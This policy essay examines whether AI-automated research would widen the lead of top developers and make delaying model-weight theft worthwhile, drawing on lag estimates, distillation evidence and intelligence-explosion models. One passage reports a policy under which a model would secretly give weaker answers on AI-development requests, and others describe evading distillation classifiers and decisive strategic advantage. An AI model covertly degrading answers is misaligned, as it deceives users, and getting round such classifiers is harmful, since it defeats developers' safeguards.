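# Whether automated AI research would stop rivals catching up and make delaying the theft of model weights valuable again

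## How rivals catch up today, and why delaying theft seems to gain little

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer may spend months of data-centre time producing them, but they are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on their own chips. Companies, governments and security researchers have proposed many ways to protect the files from theft, especially by the intelligence services of rival states, but they disagree about how much this protection gains. One reason to doubt its value is that rivals of the leading developers reach similar abilities within months without stealing any weights. One reason it may become more valuable is that the leaders increasingly use their own models to do AI research, and a head start in research may not work the same way as a head start in products.

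### What a thief gets, and what a delay is

A paying customer reaches a model over the internet, sees little besides its answers, and loses access if the developer closes the account. A thief who holds the weights has none of these limits and can run as many copies as their chips allow, train the model further for their own purposes, and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. An August 2026 report on automated AI research by IFP, a Washington think tank, calls the weights "the crown jewels" and ranks them well above anything a rival can learn from a model's answers. According to the report, well-resourced state-backed groups can steal weights today, and AI companies cannot stop them.

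Preventing theft means that a rival never gets a copy of the model weights, while delaying it means that the rival gets one later. If an intelligence service that could have taken the files this month needs another year to find a way in, the theft delay is one year. Companies cannot yet keep out the most capable states, so delay is a more modest aim than prevention and perhaps a more realistic one. (The research organisation RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5, and only SL5 addresses those states' highest-priority operations.) The value of a delay depends on what the rival does in the meantime.

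### Three ways to keep up without stealing weights

A fast follower is a developer that stays close behind the leader by reproducing, cheaply and soon, what the leader has shown to be possible. Most of the followers in this debate are Chinese companies, and most have far less computing power, or compute, than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an April essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay considers three ways followers might get enough extra out of each chip to make up for this. Each would help close the gap only if it helped followers more than the leader, since equal gains would leave a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

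The first route is to out-invent the leader, and it is the only one of the three that could put a follower ahead. Having little compute may even help. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models shook stock markets in early 2025, developed a more efficient attention mechanism and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a company with small training runs risks less by trying an unusual idea. But testing ideas also takes compute. Experiments use most of the computing budget at AI companies, and some inventions, such as the Transformer architecture that underlies modern language models, help more in larger training runs. The leaders also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. Epoch notes that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and suspects that this route favours richer companies,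 if anyone.

Followers can also reimplement what the leader has invented. They learn of it from papers, gossip, researchers who change jobs, or simply the news that something works. In the case Epoch documents most closely, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind releasing AlphaFold 2. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's architecture but not its details or the training methods. DeepMind published those the same day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

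Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread faster still. After OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, several developers followed within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own version only about two weeks after the announcement. Counting from the announcement somewhat understates how far behind the followers were, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time earlier.

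Copying does not close the gap entirely, because even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model. That might take three months, during which the leader would keep improving. Know-how also seems to leak less freely than the examples suggest. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and they could skip most of those experiments if they already knew what worked. Leaders also read followers' papers, so they can copy new methods too.

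Epoch finds the third route, distillation, the most promising. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to transfer its abilities. In the strict sense, the "student" model learns from the probabilities that the "teacher" assigns to every possible next word, but a rival with only a customer's access usually has to train on the teacher's finished answers. CNAS (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes distillation from industrial espionage and from attempts to obtain more chips. The distiller queries a model that is on sale, without obtaining its weights.

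The best public figures come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A student with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch treats this large difference between tests as a reason for suspicion, since the students may have learned the tests' kind of question better than anything broader. Epoch's broader evidence is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing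 answers from GPT-5 and its smaller sibling GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model just 56% of the time, though the smaller one does clearly worse on some other tests.

Distillation does not take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to train its distilled models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of harvesting answers from its Claude models through 10 million exchanges. If those exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

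Distillation has limits. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on GPQA, so a follower without the compute to train and run a large model cannot reproduce all of a large teacher's abilities. Broad reasoning ability also seems to require reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and followers have to build and pay for the infrastructure for this themselves. A leader can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by refusing to sell access to it.

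Overall, Epoch guesses, with low confidence and on patchy evidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. It also guesses that the other two routes give followers little that the leader doesn't also get, and that followers will probably remain some distance behind the leader.

### How far behind the followers are

There are two ways to state that distance. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best model is than the follower's on a given date. People often switch between the two in public debate, which accounts for some of the disagreement about whether China has caught up.

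When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported both the capability gap and the calendar lag. To measure the capability gap, CAISI (2026) adapted a method used to score school exams. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model a single score. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times better. To measure the calendar lag, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled and found GPT-5, then about eight months old.

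In DeepSeek's own test results, the same model appeared to match American models about two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, which anyone can download and train models on, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI also committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. This is a good reason to give less weight to estimates of two or three months that rest on benchmarks the follower picked.

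Other very small figures measure gaps in score rather than time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Such statements rest on a 2.7% American lead in March 2026, as quoted from the report by Futurism, on Arena, which ranks models by the quality of their answers. That lead could represent a week's progress or a year's, depending on how fast the leader's score had been rising.

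Epoch AI makes the conversion with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap always between four and 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use) with closed ones, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a similar lag for open models, four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

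In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks earlier estimates of America's lead looked out of date. American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that it might have collapsed. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to a tally in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A joint American and British government assessment then placed K3 about six months behind in hacking ability, as Chris McGuire explained in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations. That figure is uncertain. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based K3's score on one benchmark of 41 tasks and warned of a wider margin of error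 than for other models.

Later estimates have settled back near the old ones. IFP's August report puts the lag at about eight months, based on historical trends. In October, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the technology analyst Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The most recent estimate based on a measurement comes from a commenter called StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 23 October, scores 162 on Epoch's index. The first American model to exceed that score, GPT-5.5 Pro, did so exactly six months earlier, on 23 April. Independent estimates from 2026 range from about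 four to nine months, with most between six and eight.

The lag may be about to grow. Chinese developers are distilling American models more widely than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), but the American companies have become better at stopping them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a late-November report based on unnamed insiders, says Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if new American rules cut off its access to chips abroad. Measurements of the lag do not yet show either delay.

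### The cap on what delay can gain

The sceptical argument about theft follows almost directly from these numbers. Delaying the theft of a model helps only until the rival can build an equally capable one itself, because it then no longer needs the original.

Suppose the leader finishes a model at month 0. Under present security a rival could copy it at month *s*; better security would postpone the copying by *D* months; and the rival's own work would produce an equally capable model at month *L*. The rival has the capability as soon as either the theft or its own work succeeds, so the time that better security gains is

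gain = min(*s* + *D*, *L*) − min(*s*, *L*),

which can never exceed *L*. Take a lag of eight months, a rival who could steal the weights at once, and security that holds them off for a year. The gain is eight months. The last four months of protection buy nothing, and security that no one could ever break would also gain eight months. If the rival would have needed three months to carry out the theft in any case, the gain falls to five. With DeepSeek's own figure of two months for the lag, a year of protection would be worth two months at most.

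IFP applies the same reasoning to withholding a dangerous model from the public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos marked a jump in hacking ability in 2026, and the US government restricted its deployment. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have an equally capable model in wide use by the end of the year. That left the United States about four months from August to strengthen its defences. On this view, restricting a model or securing its weights gives defenders a few months to prepare, and the benefit depends on how well they use that time.

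The rule's arithmetic is sound, but it concerns unaided followers, and the eight months measure the lag of followers who distil the leader's models, rent its country's chips and hire people who have worked there. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, and singles out distillation as both large and fixable. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further, arguing that a regular cycle of distilling and then releasing explains this steady lag better than independent invention does. Epoch's explanation is that the compute gap has held roughly steady, and the capability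 gap with it. Both explanations fit a steady lag, so the lag alone can't show which is right.

The choice between them affects the cap. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the lead. Added to the present eight, that would make *L* fifteen months, and a theft delay of twelve months would then gain all twelve. Anthropic has argued that action against distillation and the evasion of export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both figures come from companies that would profit from these policies, so they may well be too high. Still, it is hard to dispute that protecting the weights becomes more valuable as the leader closes the follower's other routes. Protection gains little while the follower can copy the same abilities from the model's answers to customers.

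Sceptics also tend to overlook how much a delay can gain, even under the cap. If a rival could copy every new model on the day the leader finished it, and had the chips to run it, the leader would have no lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason, as long as other states can take it by distillation or theft. A delay of eight months or more, renewed with each model, therefore preserves all of today's lead, and gains little only if eight months of lead are worth little.

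The value of an eight-month lead depends on the speed of progress. IFP puts the doubling time of AI's hacking abilities at about five months, and at that rate a leader eight months ahead is about three times as capable as its follower. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at eight months, the leader would be about nine times as capable. The lag could also change. In what Epoch calls a wildcard, the companies with the most compute could run the most copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. Stealing a research-capable model, one good enough that running many copies of it markedly speeds up the making of better models, would also help the thief build the next one. It is therefore an open question whether the rule still implies that delaying theft gains little when the leader's models do the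 research.

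## The case that automated research would let the leader pull away

If followers stay eight months behind, delaying a theft of the leader's model weights can gain at most eight months. Some people in the AI industry expect followers to fall much further behind once AI systems do most of the research. A rival without the stolen weights might then never build a comparable model, so the limit on what a delay can gain would hardly matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view part of a "dominance doctrine" and collects statements of it. It quotes TechCrunch's report on a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought a lead of "mere months could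 be decisive" because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far more capable.

Amadori and colleagues summarise the reasoning as follows. Once AI systems do the research, a developer's speed depends on how good its AI researchers are. The developer with the best ones moves fastest, so any gap can only grow, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

The best models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, and followers are about as close as before. Anthropic's prediction concerned the rounds after those, so it may still come true, but the company made it while asking investors for money. The reasoning is worth considering regardless of who offers it. It depends on research speeding up once AI does it, and on the leader gaining more from the speed-up than its rivals.

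### How better models would make better models

A lot of AI research is patient, repetitive work. Researchers adjust training settings, run thousands of tests, compare models' outputs and look for ways to get more out of the same chips. Few people do it very well. Tom Davidson of Forethought, interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire such people from its rivals.

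A developer with a model as good as these researchers could run thousands or even millions of copies of it, if it had enough chips. The copies would look for better training methods, which the developer would use to train a new model. The new model would be a better researcher, need less computing power, or both, so the same chips would produce more research to put into the next model, and so on. People would limit the speed of this cycle for as long as they did an essential part of the work, but not once AI did nearly all of it.

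This loop does not require more chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines software as everything that improves AI without adding compute: training algorithms, synthetic data, techniques that developers apply after training, and better ways of using compute while a model answers. If progress in software alone keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

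AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. Those feedback loops would be slower and would depend on Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other suppliers, so no single AI developer could easily keep the gains to itself. The software loop matters most to whether one developer leaves the others behind, because it could run inside one company on computers it already has.

### When the loop speeds up

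A loop of this kind won't necessarily accelerate, because researchers find the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson wrote that the loop accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Davidson and colleagues write *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, so the condition is that *r* is greater than 1.

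Research effort here means all the effort so far, so 200 people working for a year count as twice as much as 100 people. Software counts as having doubled when it has improved enough to help AI do research as much as doubling the AI's running efficiency would. This puts improvements in quality, such as a model having better ideas, on the same scale as gains in efficiency.

An example shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research behind it and its AI systems add 10 a month, growth of 10%. By the time it has 200 units behind it, it needs to add 20 a month to keep growing at 10%. If its software has exactly doubled by then, its AI systems can add 20 a month and progress continues at the same rate. Progress speeds up if the software has more than doubled and slows down if it has less than doubled. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is already included in *r*,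 because it reduces how much each doubling of research improves the software.

Davidson and colleagues compare this with the growth of the human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, another 660 to double again, and only 40 to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. A larger population had more farmers and also more people who might invent a better way to farm.

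To put the condition in symbols, let *S* be the level of software and *R* the research effort so far. By the definition of *r*, *S* is proportional to *R*ʳ. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to estimates of *r* that Davidson and colleagues report. Its last column gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes three months and *r* never changes.

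| Estimate | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, low end | 0.5 | twice as long | about 256 years |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | about 6 years |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 23 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, central estimate | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| Training on ImageNet | 1.4 | 18% shorter | 14 months |
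| Eth and Davidson, high end | 2.0 | 29% shorter | 10 months |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

The figures for particular kinds of software come from Epoch AI, which measured how much more efficient each became as people worked on it. Davidson and colleagues consider ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the most relevant. Image recognition is still very different from a language model doing research. Davidson and Tom Houlden raised the estimate because research gives models new abilities as well as reducing the compute that existing ones need. They lowered it partly because experiments need compute, and the supply of compute doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson, who also allow for the shortage of compute for experiments, think 0.5 to 2 is reasonable.

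Both ranges run from well below 1 to well above it, and in the table Eth and Davidson's range spans ten months to two and a half centuries. Davidson and colleagues therefore give the software loop only about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. They raise this to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. All these figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and Davidson and colleagues describe their work as a rough research note. The evidence is good enough to treat a software intelligence explosion as a real possibility, but too thin to justify a plan that relies on one.

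Even Davidson told the magazine Transformer that the shortage of compute was "the strongest objection" and might stop an explosion fairly early. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told the magazine that automating research would be useful but would not produce enormous progress by itself. He also doubts that an AI system can reason its way to facts about the world that it has never observed. Davidson is less worried about this for AI research, because the developer that builds the models also produces the most relevant data, records of how people do AI research.

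Even if *r* is below 1 and research doesn't keep accelerating, replacing a small group of people with a very large number of AI researchers could produce a big jump in speed, which would then fade. Transformer mentions a study based on interviews with AI researchers that put the possible speed-up at between two and 20 times. Acceleration also can't continue for ever. As software approaches its limits, *r* falls below 1, progress levels off, and a follower on the same path keeps improving after the leader has stopped.

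### From fast research to a decisive lead

The best-known version of the claim that a leader could pull away comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he asks whether one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". A participant in KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading group on the book gave Bostrom's definition of the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

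Bostrom argues that whether the leader pulls away depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If it takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. The outcome is harder to predict in between. Suppose it takes a year, with nine months before the AI does most of the work of improving itself and then three months of very fast progress. If the leader starts six months ahead, it finishes when the follower is still three months away from fast progress. The leader might then use its advantage to disable the follower's project.

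Bostrom also gave reasons why knowledge might stop flowing from the leader to its rivals. A follower close behind the leader benefits from the leader's work, but if it falls too far back, it may no longer be able to understand the leader's methods or use them on its older systems. A rival also can't bribe or hire away an AI researcher that has no interests apart from those of the project.

In KatjaGrace's reading group, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Christiano pointed out that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave the billion-dollar project under discussion smaller than the world's militaries. KatjaGrace added that, until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes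 from the rest of the world, which is presumably improving at a similar speed.

The point about size is weaker when the leader is a country. Christiano has since agreed that a major power might gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. KatjaGrace's point applies to both countries and companies.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader could pull away without a sudden jump in progress. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead could have conquered the rest. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs ten to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

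Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get that far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them private, and each can use whatever is public plus its own private stock. The project with the largest private stock has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If discoveries also speed up further discoveries, its stock grows faster still.

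Whether the leader can keep its secrets depends on leaks, spies and the need to sell products. Kokotajlo expected none of these to speed up along with research. Similar people would work in similar institutions on similar computer networks, so secrets would leak only slightly faster than today while the leader produced them 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. A leading developer could also operate for several years on money from investors, a parent company or a government instead of sales. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" as progress took off, and put the chance that one project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. Kokotajlo was writing out of concern about AI escaping human control and had no product to sell, but described the part about leaks as a guess.

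### The gap can grow while the lag stays the same

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that it rested on a confusion between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. If all projects keep their discoveries to themselves, the leader's extra ideas help it find more, so its lead in ideas grows but its lead in time does not. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

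The same thing happens with two identical AI developers, one of which starts six months after the other. In the table below, both developers' scores rise slowly at first and then faster. The scores are invented, but any accelerating path would show the same pattern.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 109 | 100 | 9 | 6 months |
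| 12 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 6 months |
| 18 | 145 | 124 | 21 | 6 months |
| 24 | 172 | 145 | 27 | 6 months |

The capability gap triples in a year and a half while the calendar lag stays the same. Amadori and colleagues conflate the two in their summary when they move from a gap that can only grow to a lead that nobody can overcome. Aschenbrenner's remark about "mere months" depends only on the capability gap, and so does Bostrom's example, in which the follower stays exactly six months behind. That follower will still reach the leader's level six months later unless the leader stops it first. Anthropic's pitch deck went further, because being "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" requires the lag itself to grow.

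A growing gap makes each month that theft is delayed more valuable, but the maximum number of months a delay can gain increases only if the lag grows.

The lag between the two developers grows if the follower takes longer than the leader did to get from one level of ability to the next. If the leader took four months and the follower later takes six, the lag grows by two months; if the follower takes three, it shrinks by one. Acceleration alone doesn't change the lag unless something makes the follower slower or faster than the leader was at the same stage. The usual comparison, of the developers' speeds on the same date, can't show whether the lag is growing, since the leader in the table is always faster simply because it is further along.

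Shared progress makes the follower faster. Suppose the leader has 90 private ideas and the follower gains ten ideas a month, so the lag is nine months. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the follower covers the same 90 ideas in less than a month, and the leader needs 900 to stay nine months ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, its lead measured in months shrinks dramatically, even though its lead in ideas grows slightly. Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for only a small share of the world's progress would find it very hard to keep a lead of several years. He estimated that a single company doing 30% of the research that mattered at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share.

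### What would make the lag grow

The lag can grow only if the follower has less compute for research than the leader had at the same stage, or learns less from the leader than it does now.

In theory, a leader with more compute could pull far ahead. In the simple model behind the table of *r* values, the speed of research at a given level of software is proportional to the number of chips, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would need ten years to make the progress the leader made in one. The real slowdown is probably smaller, since many copies working in parallel will often duplicate one another's work. The added lag also depends on how long the explosion lasts. If the follower takes 50% longer than the leader at every stage, an explosion that takes the leader a year adds six months to the lag, but one that takes the leader two months adds only one. A very fast explosion could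 therefore open an enormous gap in capability while barely changing how many months the follower is behind.

The lag has held roughly steady even though American leaders already have far more compute than their Chinese followers. Anyone who expects the lag to grow therefore has to explain what automation would change.

Automated research could plausibly let the leader pull away by making the supply of researchers depend on chips. A developer short of compute can still hire talented people, and China has many. If the researchers were copies of a model, a developer short of chips would also be short of researchers.

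In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that keeping chips from China could give the United States a lasting lead in AI. If China could get millions of chips, he wrote, both the United States and China would have AI better than almost all humans at almost everything. If it could not, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a time. Because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this "at least the possibility" and said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last. Later quotations, including the one in a footnote in Amadori and colleagues, tend to omit this caveat.

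Amodei also made a more testable forecast. Amodei argued that several companies could match OpenAI's first reasoning model only because the new kind of training was still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Spending has since risen a great deal, but several Chinese companies still make good reasoning models and the lag has not widened. If the forecast was wrong, the reason may be that Amodei underestimated how much followers could learn from the leaders' models, a question the essay deliberately set aside.

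Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts more weight on the feedback loop between compute and algorithms. Developers with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements to their algorithms. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models take over AI research, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. It also expects the gap in compute to grow, citing an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

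Even so, Anthropic doesn't predict that automated research alone will make the lag grow. Its figure of 12 to 24 months still depends on the United States tightening its chip controls and curbing distillation. In the paper's hopeful scenario for 2028, the government has done both, the lead is still growing, and China doesn't match that year's biggest American advances until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, it has done neither, and Chinese developers remain only a few months behind, partly because they use American models to do their own AI research. This seriously qualifies the case for a growing lead, because a leader that sells its best research model also gives its followers some of the speed-up.

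Anthropic presents the figure as a judgement, with no calculation behind it. The company also has a commercial interest in these policies, as it did when its chief executive argued for export controls a year earlier. Neither point makes the mechanism wrong. The argument that more compute leads to more research is sound as far as it goes, and Davidson and Kokotajlo, who had no chips or models to sell, reached similar ideas about feedback. But the particular number deserves less trust than the direction of the effect.

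The leader could prevent its followers from sharing in the speed-up by keeping its best model to itself. Davidson told Transformer that companies might do this once their own AI systems produced most of their progress. At that point a model might be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Keeping the model internal would also stop rivals from distilling it, and outsiders might not know how good it was. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought that companies were at most one release ahead of what they sold. Investors expected to see the companies' best work, and secrecy was expensive. Kokotajlo's review also notes that a project that doesn't sell its discoveries earns less, and that a less secretive competitor may overtake it.

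A reader of the review suggested that the original argument might survive in a weaker form. Spying and leaking depend on people and institutions, so they may speed up much less than the technology does, and a leader could then keep a growing share of its discoveries private. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter and that a decisive lead was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions. But Kokotajlo said it was unclear whether this effect would outweigh another one, which is that leads measured in time shrink when everyone's research gets faster.

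## The case that followers would still keep up

A leader pulls away only if it keeps most of the benefit of automated research for itself, and sceptics doubt that it could. A model good enough to do AI research is also a valuable product, and once the leader sells it, rivals can use it for their own research. Even if the leader doesn't sell the model, its ideas can still leave the company, and automation may help followers use them.

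### Renting the leader's researcher

Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, makes the case with a hypothetical example. OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to train GPT-7, and then uses GPT-7 to train GPT-8. It releases GPT-8, and a fast follower uses that model to train GPT-9. The follower is now ahead and has spent far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Taken literally, this overstates the follower's advantage. OpenAI would have GPT-8 as well, and would have started on its own GPT-9 before anyone else could buy access. The follower could also use GPT-8 but wouldn't have its weights, so it would have to train a model of that size from scratch, with GPT-8 as an assistant. The follower could overtake OpenAI only if OpenAI paused or made a serious mistake.

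A follower could stay close to the leader without overtaking it. Suppose the two developers have the same number of chips, the follower is eight months behind, and the leader sells each new model four months after first using it. If the follower buys each model as soon as it goes on sale, it always does research with the model the leader was using four months earlier, so it progresses as fast as the leader did then. This wait accounts for four months of its lag. The other four months come from an older deficit, equal to the progress made in four months at today's speed. That deficit stays the same size, so once research runs four times as fast, the follower can cover it in one month. Its total lag then falls to five months, and would approach four with further acceleration.

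Buying access would also help a developer that has too few chips to run many AI researchers itself, because the copies it rented would run in the leader's data centres. It would still need its own chips for experiments and training. If it had half as many chips as the leader for that work, it could keep falling further behind however good its rented researchers were.

### What it takes to shut rivals out

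However, the leader can refuse to share its model. A company with the only model able to speed up research "has every reason to guard that advantage jealously", according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. It could sell the model to everyone except its competitors, limit how much outsiders use it, or keep it for its own staff.

Contracts alone don't keep competitors from using a company's models. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but in February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

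In June Anthropic added a technical barrier by releasing Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, lists distillation and the development of frontier language models among the things they detect. The second category includes building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user.

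Fable's restriction on AI development was secret at first. Under the original policy, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes in full, Fable would have answered requests for help with AI development less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many AI researchers objected that they could no longer trust any answer Fable gave them, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the restriction in place, and quoted experts who thought Chinese developers would now find it very hard to speed up their work with Fable.

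Blocking rivals from using Fable to develop frontier models may not stop them from keeping up. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes the border between developing frontier models and other AI research as extremely blurry, so a strict classifier will block harmless work and a lenient one will let rivals through. A rival could also divide a project into pieces that look like ordinary programming. If Fable still blocks a request, the rival can take it to Opus 4.8, which sets it back by only one generation of assistant.

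Kimi K3 is an early but unclear test. Moonshot released it on 16 July and said that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls this the Chinese government's first direct response.

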